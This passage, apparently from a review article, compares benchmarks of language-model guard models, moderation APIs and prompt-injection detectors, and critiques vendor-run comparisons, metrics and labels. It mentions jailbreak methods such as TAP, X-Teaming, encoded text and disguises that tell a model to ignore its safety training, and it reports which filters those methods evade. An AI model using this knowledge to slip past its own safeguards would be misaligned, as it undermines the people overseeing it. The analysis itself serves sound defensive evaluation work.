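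The other three attacks, including X-Teaming and TAP, adapted as they ran and produced different prompts for each defence, so a change in the success rate could come from the filter or from a luckier run of the attack. TAP succeeded against Vicuna 53% of the time without a filter and 83% of the time with the perplexity filter, which had let every prompt through. A filter that blocks nothing can't make a model more vulnerable, so most of that 30-point difference must come from variation between runs of the attack.

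Each automated attack used only 100 harmful requests, so one more success raises its ASR by one percentage point. On Llama-3-8B, the best six defences in the table have mean ASRs between 13.5% and 15.8%. The underlying data contain swings as large as TAP's, so one run of each attack isn't enough to rank those six.

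## Comparisons run by the makers of guard models

Many published scores for guard models come from teams that built one of the models being compared. A team introducing a new guard publishes a table comparing it with older ones, usually including OpenAI's moderation API and a version of Llama Guard. The new guard nearly always comes first, partly because a team whose guard lost would have little reason to publish. The measurements can still be useful, but they depend heavily on which prompts, labels and settings the team chose.

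### GuardrailAgent against three older defences

Chang and colleagues tested GuardrailAgent on attacks against ChatGLM3-6B, Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo. They picked these older models because their weak safety training makes the filter's effect easier to see. GuardrailAgent compares each prompt with a store of about 2,400 prompts from public jailbreak collections, then with summaries of 30 research papers about attacks. The other defences ran at their default settings.

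| Defence | Attack prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 33–40% | 2.2% |
| Prompt Guard | 53–59% | 0.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 68–69% | 0.1% |
| GuardrailAgent | 91–93% | 1.6% |

(The ranges cover the three chat models and count only flags on prompts.)

The false-positive rates come from 1,000 very easy prompts. Chang and colleagues asked ChatGPT for "legal and unharmful prompts" and collected 900 plain instructions, such as a request for an email asking a professor for more time on homework. The other 100 use role-play, such as a museum curator planning an activity about the greenhouse effect. They did not ask ChatGPT to include alarming words or sensitive subjects, so the test provides little evidence about the harmless prompts that filters most often block.

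Chang and colleagues print two of GuardrailAgent's 16 false positives. Both are role-play prompts that matched supposed jailbreaks in its store. The printed parts of those stored prompts ask for a coding tutor and a travel itinerary, so the store may contain harmless prompts labelled as attacks. If all 16 false positives were role-play prompts, GuardrailAgent's false-positive rate on that group would be 16%.

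The detection rates depend on the mix of attacks. For ChatGLM3-6B, they match a plain average over nine attack families, each applied to the same 160 harmful requests. Prompt Guard flagged every prompt in four families but none in the two that use encoded text. Llama Guard 4 flagged nearly all the encoded prompts, though the harmless set can't show whether it would flag harmless encoded text too. Without those two families, Prompt Guard would average 69% and Llama Guard 4 64%, even counting its flags on answers. On WildJailbreak, a separate set that the averages seem to leave out, GuardrailAgent caught 87.5%, OpenAI's service 49.2% and Prompt Guard 43.8%, which reverses the order of the last two in the averages.

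GuardrailAgent had an advantage, though, because its store and research summaries covered many of the attack families in the test. The test also used the original 2024 version of Prompt Guard, which Meta has since replaced. A fairer test of the design started with an empty store and let GuardrailAgent learn from attacks that its answer check caught. Its detection rate on prompts rose from 3.3% to 80.0% after about 90 attack prompts. The system is slow, taking 6.8 seconds on average to check a prompt and another 3.6 seconds to check an answer.

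Chang and colleagues also ran a test using only prompts that had drawn harmful answers from ChatGLM3-6B. An attack counted as caught if the system flagged either the prompt or the answer. GuardrailAgent caught 88.5% of these attacks, Llama Guard 4 64.8% and OpenAI's service 45.5%. Checking the answers added little, since Llama Guard 4 flagged the harmful answer in only 13.7% of the cases where it had missed the prompt, and OpenAI's service in 3.1%.

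In the main table, Llama Guard 4's detection rate on GPT-3.5-turbo is 69.4% for prompts alone but 69.1% for prompts and answers combined. The combined rate counts every attack flagged at either stage, so it can't be lower if both rates come from the same run. They may come from separate runs. The gap amounts to three or four prompts and barely affects the comparison.

### Training and test data from the same sources

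In *A Multi-Perspective Benchmark and Moderation Model for Evaluating Safety and Adversarial Robustness*, Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2026) merged 13 public datasets into one called GuardEval. They trained a guard model, GGuard, on part of GuardEval and tested it on nearly 6,000 other items. They report a macro F1 (the plain average of the F1 scores for unsafe and safe items) of 0.832 for GGuard, compared with 0.64 for OpenAI's API and 0.61 for Llama Guard 3.

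The team removed 202 near-duplicates from the test data, but GGuard had still learned from the same 13 sources, including their labelling habits. Some of the labels are odd, such as "unsafe" for a request for a detailed plan to reconstruct the Taj Mahal. Most of the dataset also concerns topics other than jailbreaks, since 54% of its prompts come from collections on hate speech and social norms.

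GGuard's lead over OpenAI's API may be smaller than the headline figure of 0.19. A more detailed table in the same paper gives GGuard a macro F1 of 0.776 on prompts, and an F1 of 0.828 for the unsafe class alone. If OpenAI's 0.64 is a macro F1, the lead is about 0.14. On five datasets from outside GuardEval, GGuard averaged 0.78 and OpenAI's API 0.70, though OpenAI's API did better on two of them.

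According to the detailed table, GGuard caught 85.8% of unsafe prompts but also flagged 31.5% of safe ones, a false positive rate that can't be read from either headline F1 score. Raising the threshold to 0.95 cut that rate to 8.3%, but GGuard then missed 35.2% of the unsafe prompts. The false positive rate was also 45 to 49 percentage points higher for harmless text about Black or Muslim people than for harmless text about nonbinary people, the team's comparison group.

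ServiceNow had a similar advantage in one of its tests of AprielGuard. It built its own benchmark of AI agents using tools, based on its own list of vulnerabilities, and had trained AprielGuard partly on agent tasks. *AprielGuard* reports that the guard caught 91% of the attacks and flagged 1% of the harmless cases. Llama Guard 4 caught 20% and flagged 27%, which is worse than random flagging. Prompt Guard 2 caught 75% but flagged 71%. These results suggest that guards made for chat don't transfer well to agent tasks, but they don't show how well AprielGuard would do on another company's agent tasks.

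### Averages that flatter a guard

The Qwen team at Alibaba tested Qwen3Guard on seven public sets of English prompts. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives the largest version an average F1 of 90.0 out of 100, compared with 87.0 for PolyGuard, the best of the older guards, and 75.9 for Llama Guard 4. The report's table doesn't include OpenAI's moderation API.

According to a note under the table, Qwen3Guard's average uses the better of its strict and loose mode scores on each dataset. Only strict mode flags controversial prompts.

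| Test set | Strict mode F1 | Loose mode F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI's moderation set | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 |
| **Average** | **86.2** | **86.3** |

Qwen3Guard's lead on prompts comes from switching modes between datasets. Either mode alone averages slightly less than PolyGuard, and an operator has to choose a mode before knowing what users will send. On model answers, Qwen3Guard leads in both modes. Strict mode averages 83.6 on seven sets of answers and loose mode 82.4, compared with 79.9 for the best older guard.

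Two of the prompt sets, SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, contain only harmful prompts. A guard that flagged every prompt would score 100 on both, so including them raises the average score of any guard that flags prompts readily.

ServiceNow's main comparison has a related problem. On ten public sets of attacks, AprielGuard caught 92% and flagged 11% of the harmless prompts, while Prompt Guard 2 caught 77% and flagged 17%, and Llama Guard 4 caught 48% and flagged 6%. One of the ten, WildJailbreak, appears to have 2,000 harmful prompts and only 210 harmless ones. A model that flagged every prompt in that set would get an F1 of 0.95, and AprielGuard scored 0.96. This score is therefore almost no evidence that AprielGuard can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, although its overall false-positive rate of 11% shows that it doesn't flag everything.

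### Leaderboards from companies that sell guards

Guardrails AI, which sells guardrail software, announced a comparison of more than 20 products, including its own, in *Introducing the AI Guardrails Index* (2025). The comparison covers six areas, including jailbreak detection. On the index's jailbreak page, the company's detector scores 0.8118 and Claude 3 Haiku, a general model acting as judge, scores 0.8101. Microsoft's Prompt Shields scores 0.7331 and Prompt Guard 0.6663. The company calls its detector the "top performer", but its lead of 0.0017 could easily disappear with a different sample of prompts.

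The scores appear to be "Max F1", the highest F1 each detector reaches at any threshold. Choosing the threshold on the test prompts gives a higher score than an operator could expect on new prompts. Role-play attacks make up 46% of the 2,950 attack samples the page lists, which favours detectors that are good at recognising them.

White Circle, another company that sells guards, released *CircleGuardBench* together with two guard models. The company says they outperform OpenAI's tools and Prompt Guard on all key measures, and gives a sales address for anyone who wants to try them. The benchmark covers 17 categories of harm and uses jailbreaks that language models wrote. Three other models judged the responses, and White Circle removed any on which the judges disagreed. That probably made the labels more consistent, but it also removed borderline cases, where guards are most likely to differ.

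White Circle ranks guards by a score that combines F1 with speed. A guard that exceeds the time limit gets at most 0.7, even with perfect F1 scores, so a faster but less accurate guard can rank above it. This ranking may suit a live chatbot, but a buyer who cares mostly about missed attacks would need to see the F1 scores separately.

### The makers' case for testing their own guards

Developers have a reasonable argument for running these comparisons themselves. They know what policy their guard should enforce and how to set it up, and an outside tester may get either wrong. The Qwen team argues that public datasets follow conflicting policies. Some label a borderline prompt safe because the model can still answer it responsibly, while others label it unsafe to keep it away from the model. Qwen3Guard's results support this, since strict mode scores 15 points higher than loose mode on Aegis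 but 14 points lower on ToxicChat. A tester who knew only one mode could mistake a disagreement about labels for a fault in the guard.

Other teams' results for Qwen3Guard illustrate the risk. ServiceNow ran both modes on ToxicChat, Aegis and OpenAI's moderation set, and five of the six F1 scores came within two points of the Qwen team's own. But on a dataset from the makers of WildGuard, ServiceNow gave Qwen3Guard an F1 of 0.01 out of 1. The Qwen team had reported 88.9 out of 100 for strict mode on WildGuardTest, which comes from the same makers. ServiceNow was measuring how well the guard detected attacks, while the Qwen team was measuring how well it detected harmful prompts. Qwen3Guard has a separate "jailbreak" category, so ServiceNow may have counted only that label as a detection. Whatever the cause, a score that low reflects the scoring method more than the guard's performance.

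Set-up problems may also explain some GuardEval results. WildGuard scored 0.889 on its own test set but 0.278 on GuardEval. If 0.278 is a macro F1, it is slightly worse than the score of about 0.29 that a guard would get by labelling every prompt safe. ShieldGemma, a Google guard designed to apply one policy at a time, gave near-zero scores when Machlovi and colleagues prompted it with several policies at once, and they left it out of most of their analysis.

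Following the documentation avoids some of these errors. Artificial Analysis ran each guard as its developers describe, but several guards need the operator to supply a policy. The policy it wrote for ShieldGemma covered more than the four kinds of harm that Google says the guard detects, so the task was broader than the one Google designed it for.

But the same argument weakens the makers' own tables. A developer knows its own guard well but tests the others as an outsider. If outsiders often choose the wrong settings, the new guard's score may be accurate while the older guards' scores are too low, which exaggerates the new guard's lead. A maker's table can show that a guard did better on the stated prompts with the stated versions and settings, but not that it would keep its lead on other prompts or after someone had tuned the other guards with equal care.

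In an independent test of ten guard models, Young (2025) found that Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3% (*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*).

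## Independent benchmarks of guard models and moderation APIs

Young tested the ten guards on 1,445 prompts covering 21 categories of attack. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy has a 95% confidence interval of 83.4% to 87.1%. But accuracy combines misses and false positives, so an operator can't tell which error to expect. Several larger tests by people who don't sell guards report the two error rates separately.

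Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published GuardBench, an early independent benchmark, in 2024. It combines 40 datasets, five of them new, and has prompts in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. IBM's Granite Guardian models took six of the top ten places when the leaderboard opened in 2025, according to IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*. The best four scored 85% or 86%, and the best guard from NVIDIA or Meta scored 82%. IBM was advertising its own success, but it didn't run the test. ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 1B have nearly identical averages on GuardBench (70.85 and 70.78), although ShieldGemma has about six times as many parameters. GuardBench doesn't report cost or delay, and the original study predates most of the guards now in use.

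### Plain harmful requests in BELLS-O

BELLS-O (Waibl and colleagues, June 2026, since revised) is the most detailed independent comparison. It measures detection, false positives, delay and cost for 33 systems from 17 developers. Its predecessor, BELLS, found that general chat models, when simply asked whether a prompt was harmful, did better than commercial filters. BELLS-O reports a similar result for jailbreaks but not for plain harmful requests.

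The plain test has 1,400 prompts, with 100 in each of 11 categories of harm and 300 harmless ones. Most categories mix hand-written prompts, prompts from existing datasets and machine-written prompts. The team reworded the machine-written ones so that no model would benefit from recognising a related model's style. Two of the researchers approved every prompt. A second set of 1,300 prompts with answers tests how well each system checks a model's output.

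The general models all received the same short instruction to reply 1 for a harmful text and 0 for a harmless one. These are some of the results, averaged over five runs:

| System | Kind | Prompts: detection | Prompts: FPR | Answers: detection | Answers: FPR | Delay per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B (strict) | guard model | 94.9% | 0.0% | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.19 s |
| gpt-oss-120b | general model | 93.5% | 0.3% | 94.6% | 0.2% | 0.72 s |
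| Granite Guardian 3.3 | guard model | 93.1% | 0.3% | 91.3% | 0.0% | 0.19 s |
| Ministral 3B | general model | 92.9% | 1.7% | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.43 s |
| WildGuard | guard model | 92.5% | 0.3% | 91.3% | 0.0% | 0.17 s |
| Lakera Guard | hosted guard | 89.6% | 20.3% | 93.9% | 14.0% | 0.21 s |
| GPT-5.2 | general model | 89.5% | 0.3% | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.04 s |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | moderation API | 74.1% | 2.3% | 69.9% | 0.7% | 0.34 s |
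| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | general model | 74.0% | 0.0% | 91.3% | 0.0% | not timed |
| Llama Guard 4 | guard model | 70.4% | 2.0% | 82.3% | 2.7% | 0.29 s |
| Azure AI Content Safety | moderation API | 52.9% | 1.7% | not reported | not reported | not timed |
| ShieldGemma 2B | guard model | 18.3% | 0.0% | 18.0% | 0.0% | 0.03 s |

(Azure's figures come from a single run, and Lakera Guard's on answers from four.)

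The best guard models and the best general models both have detection rates of about 93% to 96%, and Waibl and colleagues found no significant difference between them. Most systems wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the harmless prompts. By median response time, the guards were about five times faster than the general models. Part of that gap arises because many guards ran on rented graphics cards and their times include no network delay, while the general models were called over a network. Among systems called over a network, the guards were still about three times faster.

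Cost depends mostly on how the operator runs the model. Checking 1,000 prompts with Qwen3Guard-8B cost about 13 cents when a rented graphics card handled one prompt at a time, twice the price of using gpt-oss-120b through a hosting company. Qwen3Guard's cost fell to less than half a cent when a different card processed hundreds of prompts together. GPT-5.2 cost about 49 cents per 1,000 prompts.

The low false-positive rates are less impressive than they look. Waibl and colleagues left out borderline cases, so all 300 harmless prompts are plainly harmless. The sample is also small enough that a guard that flagged none of them could still have a true false-positive rate as high as 1.3%. Harmless questions full of violent words, like those in XSTest, would be a harder test.

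The wording of the instruction also affected the general models' accuracy. In a separate trial, a longer instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 74.5% to 84.5% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 93.9% to 86.1%. Waibl and colleagues used the short instruction for every model, so an operator could get higher accuracy from Sonnet than its place in the table suggests.

### What the moderation APIs miss

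OpenAI's omni-moderation caught 74.1% of the harmful prompts, compared with the 17.1% that the IBM team measured for OpenAI's previous moderation model. But BELLS-O's plain prompts are much easier for a content classifier than the IBM team's mixture, so the service itself may have improved by less than this difference.

Most of the service's misses fall in three of the 11 categories. It caught 38.0% of prompts about manipulation (which includes scams and phishing), 46.2% of those about privacy and 47.2% of those about cheating, plagiarism and spam. It caught an average of 85.4% across the other eight categories. None of the service's own categories is specifically about privacy or plagiarism. Many operators also wouldn't want to block help with an essay.

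Azure's content classifier, a different endpoint from the attack detector the IBM team tested, shows the same pattern more strongly. It scores text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. It caught an average of 87% in the five BELLS-O categories closest to those, but only 24.5% in the other six, including 7% for cyberattacks and 13% for privacy. It might suit a discussion forum but would do little to stop requests for malware.

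The overall rates of 74.1% and 52.9% therefore depend heavily on how many of BELLS-O's categories each service covers. The best guard models have far smaller gaps. Qwen3Guard-8B caught at least 85% in every category, including 99% for cyberattacks and 93% for privacy.

Hosted systems can also change between tests. Waibl and colleagues compared their results with a run about six months earlier and found that Lakera Guard's detection rate on answers had risen by 7.8 percentage points and its false-positive rate on prompts had risen from 16.0% to 20.3%. They think the vendor probably updated the product. The rates for OpenAI's service changed by no more than one percentage point.

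### Jailbreaks, and harmless requests in jailbreak form

Waibl and colleagues tested 14 general models and five attack detectors on jailbreaks. They ran each specialised system only on its main use, so the jailbreak test left out the moderation APIs and content guards such as Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 4. The benchmark therefore can't show whether the guards that do best on plain requests also beat general models on disguised ones.

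The 19,049 prompts come from four sources. The first, built for the study, applies the same nine kinds of disguise to 620 harmful and 100 harmless requests. The second, called BET, applies hundreds of combinations of disguises to ten harmful requests and one harmless sentence. The others are WildJailbreak and a set of 1,364 jailbreak prompts that people shared online. A harmless request in jailbreak form counts as harmless, so flagging it is an error.

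The mean columns below give each source equal weight. The last two columns cover only the team's own set, where harmful and harmless requests were disguised in the same ways.

| System | Kind | Mean detection | Mean FPR | Own set: harmful flagged | Own set: harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | attack detector | 95.3% | 81.9% | 85.7% | 53.6% |
| PIGuard | attack detector | 72.7% | 58.5% | 53.5% | 52.3% |
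| LLM Guard | attack detector | about 63% | 50.4% | 55.7% | 56.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | attack detector | about 52% | about 31% | about 18% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | general model | 90.5% | 15.9% | 84.4% | 7.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | general model | 88.2% | 14.7% | 83.4% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | general model | 86.4% | 12.5% | 83.4% | 4.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | general model | 77.7% | 14.4% | 75.8% | 16.9% |
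| Mistral Large 3 | general model | 68.2% | 6.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |

The median false-positive rate was 50.4% for the attack detectors and 14.2% for the general models. Lakera Guard had the highest detection rate, but it flagged more than 80% of harmless prompts.

On the team's own set, PIGuard and LLM Guard flagged about the same share of harmless requests as harmful ones. Their verdicts depended almost entirely on the disguise around the request, which attack detectors are built to recognise. GPT-5.2 flagged harmful requests at more than ten times the rate of harmless ones, so its verdicts depended mostly on the request itself.

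BELLS-O also includes two prompt-injection datasets, which together have 1,766 harmless prompts. PIGuard, LLM Guard and Prompt Guard 2 each flagged fewer than 1% of these, so there is little reason to expect them to flag half of ordinary traffic. The number of false alarms depends on how many users write harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. There may be few such users on a customer-service bot and many more on a site where people write role-play stories. Lakera Guard is an exception, because on its default policy it also flagged about a fifth of the plainest harmless prompts.

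BET somewhat inflates the detectors' median false-positive rate. All 836 of its harmless prompts contain the same sentence, but they count for a third of each system's mean false-positive rate. Without BET, the medians are about 44% for the detectors and 14% for the general models, so the gap remains. The two Prompt Guard 2 models would drop to about 21% and 14%, within the range of the general models, but they missed most of the attacks in the team's own set.

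The detectors did best on the prompts shared online, where their median detection rate was 91.8%, compared with about 73% for the general models. These prompts most resemble the jailbreaks that detectors are trained on. Some may also be reusable templates without a particularly harmful request, which a model asked about harm would have good reason not to flag. Waibl and colleagues report no false-positive rate for this source because nobody had verified that its ordinary prompts were harmless.

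General models also had trouble with the form of prompts. One disguise puts the request inside structured text that also tells the model to ignore its safety training. The median general model flagged 43.5% of harmless requests in that form, and the median detector flagged 82%, though many operators would be happy to block such prompts even when the request is harmless. With another disguise, 17 of the 19 systems caught fewer than half of the harmful requests. The two that caught most of them also flagged 88% and 100% of the harmless ones, so neither was much help in telling the two apart.

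### Newer general models and missing verdicts

Newer or larger general models mostly raised fewer false alarms, but rarely caught more attacks. In five of the six pairs that Waibl and colleagues compared, the newer or larger model had a lower false-positive rate, and in three of those five it also had a lower detection rate. Ministral 14B flagged 9.7% of harmless prompts, compared with 29.3% for Ministral 3B, but it also detected fewer attacks (68.3% compared with 74.4%). From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, both rates fell by about four percentage points or less, which could simply reflect a stricter standard for calling something harmful, similar to raising a classifier's threshold.

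Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a false-positive rate of 14.4%, compared with 25.6% for Sonnet 4.5, at nearly the same detection rate. These figures include the effect of the safety classifiers that Anthropic runs on requests to its service, which stopped nearly a fifth of the prompts sent to Sonnet 4.6 across the jailbreak and injection tests. BELLS-O counts each stop as a verdict of "harmful". Excluding these stops lowers the false-positive rate to 3.5% for Sonnet 4.6 and 14.2% for Sonnet 4.5. An outside developer who uses Claude as a judge through Anthropic's service would also get the classifiers, so the higher figures may be more realistic.

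Refusal training can also interfere with a model's use as a judge. On the same tests, gpt-oss-20b gave no usable verdict for about a quarter of the prompts, usually because it wrote a refusal instead of a 1 or a 0. Waibl and colleagues exclude those prompts, so gpt-oss-20b's rates cover only the prompts it classified. If an operator treated every refusal as a flag, the detection gap between gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b would fall from 18.5 points to 11.1.

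All the jailbreak figures come from one run. Results on the plain test barely changed over five runs, but the jailbreak results may vary more, because jailbreak prompts lie closer to the boundary between verdicts and the team used the providers' default settings, which can allow some randomness. BELLS-O's prompts are also single messages, so they don't include attacks that develop over a conversation, like the X-Teaming attack that defeated nearly every filter in Wang and colleagues' tests. The benchmark also has no real traffic from a deployed product and, for the reason given earlier, no prompts that software optimised against a particular model.

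### Prompt injection

Two dedicated detectors caught more prompt injections than any general model. Lakera Guard caught 95.6% with a false-positive rate of 14.4%, and PIGuard caught 92.1% with a false-positive rate of 0.3%. The best general model, gpt-oss-120b, caught 69.2%.

Nearly all of that lead comes from the deepset collection, where PIGuard caught 85.2% of the injections and no general model caught more than 50%. In the other dataset, PIGuard caught 99.0% and GPT-5.2 caught 96.0%. Waibl and colleagues asked the general models whether prompts were harmful, not whether they were injections. Many deepset injections ask for nothing harmful, so a model that correctly answered "not harmful" would have been scored as missing them. An instruction written for injections might close much of the gap, so these results are stronger evidence that PIGuard can detect injections than that general models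 can't.

### Whether to rank guards by recall

Waibl and colleagues give a system's detection rate little weight unless its false-positive rate is low enough. By that standard, Lakera Guard's 95.3% detection rate on jailbreaks doesn't make it a good choice. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), by contrast, argue in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* that missing harmful content is a greater risk than flagging safe content, and they rank 14 open guards by recall (the detection rate).

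Their test has 79,331 samples, 43,393 of them unsafe. The paper reports recall and precision, and the false-positive rates below are calculated from these using the same formula as for the IBM team's results.

| Guard | Recall | FPR | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-4B, strict | 84.0% | 46.0% | 68.8% | 0.756 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 77.3% | 31.2% | 74.9% | 0.761 |
| WildGuard | 73.8% | 33.2% | 72.9% | 0.734 |
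| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 68.8% | 25.1% | 76.8% | 0.726 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B, loose | 46.8% | 6.9% | 89.1% | 0.613 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 45.5% | 11.9% | 82.2% | 0.586 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 33.3% | 11.0% | 78.5% | 0.468 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 24.9% | 7.2% | 80.7% | 0.380 |
| A filter that flags everything | 100% | 100% | 54.7% | 0.707 |

(The last row is a calculation for comparison. A chart in the paper implies higher false-positive rates for most guards, but the accuracy figures and the results for separate datasets both agree with the rates above.)

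Qwen3Guard ranks first by recall, rather than tenth, because Harsh and colleagues counted its "controversial" label as unsafe instead of safe. They argue that catching 37% more harmful content outweighs the extra false positives, but the false positive rate rises from 6.9% to 46.0%. Even with this stricter labelling, Qwen3Guard ranks only fifth by accuracy.

Recall alone can't be the main measure, because a filter that flags everything would get a perfect score. F1 doesn't fully solve the problem. More than half the samples in this dataset are unsafe, so the same filter would still have a higher F1 score than eight of the 14 guards.

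The mix also makes it hard to see how many people the false positives would affect. Suppose a service receives a million prompts, of which 1,000 are harmful. At the rates in the table, Qwen3Guard in loose mode would catch 468 of the harmful prompts and wrongly flag about 69,000 harmless ones. Strict mode would catch 372 more but wrongly flag about 391,000 more, or roughly 1,050 harmless prompts for each additional harmful one caught. Ordinary prompts are easier to classify than the samples in this test, so the real ratio would be much lower, but the false-positive rate is still very important when only a small share of traffic is harmful.

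A refusal-trained model can also refuse some of the harmful prompts that a filter misses, but it can't answer a harmless prompt that the filter blocks, because it never receives it. This argument is weaker for models with little refusal training and for prompts that get past both the filter and the model.

Still, Harsh and colleagues' criticism of conservative guards has merit, because a guard that misses three quarters of unsafe content provides little protection even if its flags are nearly always right. High recall is also easier to justify when a flag only sends the prompt to a slower, more careful check. Comparing guards at similar false-positive rates accounts for both missed unsafe content and false alarms. At a false-positive rate of about 7%, Qwen3Guard in loose mode caught 46.8% of unsafe content and gpt-oss-safeguard caught 24.9%. That supports Harsh and colleagues' criticism of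 gpt-oss-safeguard better than the recall ranking does, at least for these samples and the policies they wrote for it.

Artificial Analysis reports recall and specificity (100% minus the false-positive rate) and leaves operators to decide which matters more. It suggests favouring recall for clinical tools and child safety, and specificity for consumer chat and creative tools. However, its headline ranking uses F1, averaged over three public datasets totalling 7,232 prompts. Each dataset has equal weight, so one prompt in XSTest (450 prompts) counts about 11 times as much as one in ToxicChat (5,083 prompts).

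The datasets also have very different shares of harmful prompts, which affects F1. A guard that caught 90% of harmful prompts and flagged 5% of harmless ones would have an F1 of about 0.92 on XSTest but about 0.70 on ToxicChat, where roughly 7% of prompts are toxic. A gap between two guards' average F1 scores could therefore come largely from false positives on one dataset.

The test fills two gaps in BELLS-O. XSTest supplies harmless prompts with alarming words, and ToxicChat supplies prompts that real people sent to a public demo of Vicuna. But those people were trying out a 2023 chatbot, and the test covers only prompts, not answers.

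The results call for some caution because NVIDIA was a partner in the project and four of the 15 models tested are its own. They include Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, which NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) dates to June 2026. Artificial Analysis says it carried out the analysis independently. It also used public datasets and published its prompts, so another team could repeat the test. The partnership could still have influenced the choice of datasets and models.

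### The same guards in different orders

Seven guards appear in both BELLS-O's plain test and Harsh and colleagues' test. Six are the same version in both, and the seventh, Qwen3Guard, differs only in size.

| Guard | BELLS-O: detection | BELLS-O: FPR | 14-guard test: detection | 14-guard test: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, strict | 94.9% | 0.0% | 84.0% | 46.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 93.1% | 0.3% | 68.8% | 25.1% |
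| WildGuard | 92.5% | 0.3% | 73.8% | 33.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 89.0% | 0.0% | 24.9% | 7.2% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 87.6% | 0.1% | 77.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 70.4% | 2.0% | 33.3% | 11.0% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 18.3% | 0.0% | 45.5% | 11.9% |

Qwen3Guard ranked first by detection in both tests, and Young ranked it first by accuracy. Llama Guard 4 missed much more than Granite Guardian in both tests, which is consistent with the lead that IBM's earlier guards had over Meta's on GuardBench. Both tests also showed that larger guards aren't necessarily better. In BELLS-O, the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard caught 92.7%, only 2.2 points less than the 8-billion-parameter version. Harsh and colleagues found no significant correlation between size and recall, and their two largest guards were among the three with the lowest recall.

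False-positive rates differ between the two tests far more than the rankings do. Strict Qwen3Guard flagged none of BELLS-O's 300 harmless prompts but nearly half of the safe samples in the other test. All of that test's safe samples, and 73% of its unsafe ones, come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web text. An automatic classifier had scored each text for toxicity, and Harsh and colleagues labelled a text unsafe if its highest score was above 0.5. Of the 31,583 texts above this threshold, 57% scored no higher than 0.6. Many of the apparent errors may therefore be disagreements about mildly rude text.

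Another problem with the labels is that each text in the collection has an opening and a continuation, and its score is the average for the two. Harsh and colleagues say they tested only prompts. If they gave the guards only the opening, a guard could be marked wrong for not flagging offensive content that appeared only in the continuation.

Almost none of the benchmark is about jailbreaks. Only 257 of its 79,331 samples come from HarmBench and StrongREJECT, the two sources made up of requests written to test refusals. Harsh and colleagues also removed samples about cybercrime, fraud and weapons, which they classed as security or privacy risks. The results are therefore more useful to a company that moderates comments than to one that wants to stop people from getting dangerous instructions.

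Two guards swapped ranks between the tests, probably mainly because of how they were configured. ShieldGemma caught 3% of the hate speech in BELLS-O and 65% in the other test. In BELLS-O, it did best on physical harm and on chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and caught 4% of the sexual content. It may have been given only Google's policy on dangerous content, which would explain this pattern. If so, 18.3% is a poor estimate of how well it performs with all its policies.

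The other is gpt-oss-safeguard, which detected 89.0% in one test and 24.9% in the other. It has no policy of its own, so Harsh and colleagues wrote one for each of their categories, and these policies may define harm more narrowly than the toxicity scores do. Even on the 154 StrongREJECT requests, which are explicitly harmful, it caught only 83.1%, while five other guards caught all of them. Qwen3Guard caught only 54.5% of the same requests, but all of those from HarmBench. The paper doesn't explain this result, and a fault in the set-up seems at least as likely as a real weakness.

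## Evidence from products in use

BELLS-O and most of the other tests described so far include no traffic from a deployed product. Field data fill part of that gap, because they contain harmful and harmless prompts in the proportions real users send them. But nobody has labelled that traffic. A developer can count the conversations its filter flags and read them to find the false positives. To find harmful prompts the filter missed, it would have to read conversations the filter passed, and harmful prompts are so rare that a sample small enough to read might not contain any.

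When nearly all conversations are harmless, a filter's false-positive rate can't be much higher than its flag rate. For example, a filter that flags 0.05% of conversations flags at most about 0.05% of the harmless ones, even if every flag is wrong. The flag rate doesn't limit the share of attacks the filter misses.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are guard models that check users' prompts to Claude and its answers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, explain how the company trains them from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language. The rules name both permitted and restricted subjects. For chemical weapons, they permit explaining high-school chemistry and restrict help with purifying controlled chemicals.

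A language model with no safety training writes requests on every subject in the rules, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes accidental refusals. The team then translates and rewords these examples, rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks, and uses a model to generate further attacks. After adding harmless prompts from contractors, the team fine-tunes two language models on the collection, one to classify prompts and one to classify answers. To cover a new danger, the team can write new rules and repeat the process.

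The answer classifier gives a score after every token, estimating whether the full answer will be harmful. The system stops the answer as soon as a score exceeds the threshold. Users can therefore start reading immediately, whereas the output filters in Wang and colleagues' survey had to wait for the model to finish.

### Attack success and refusals in two versions

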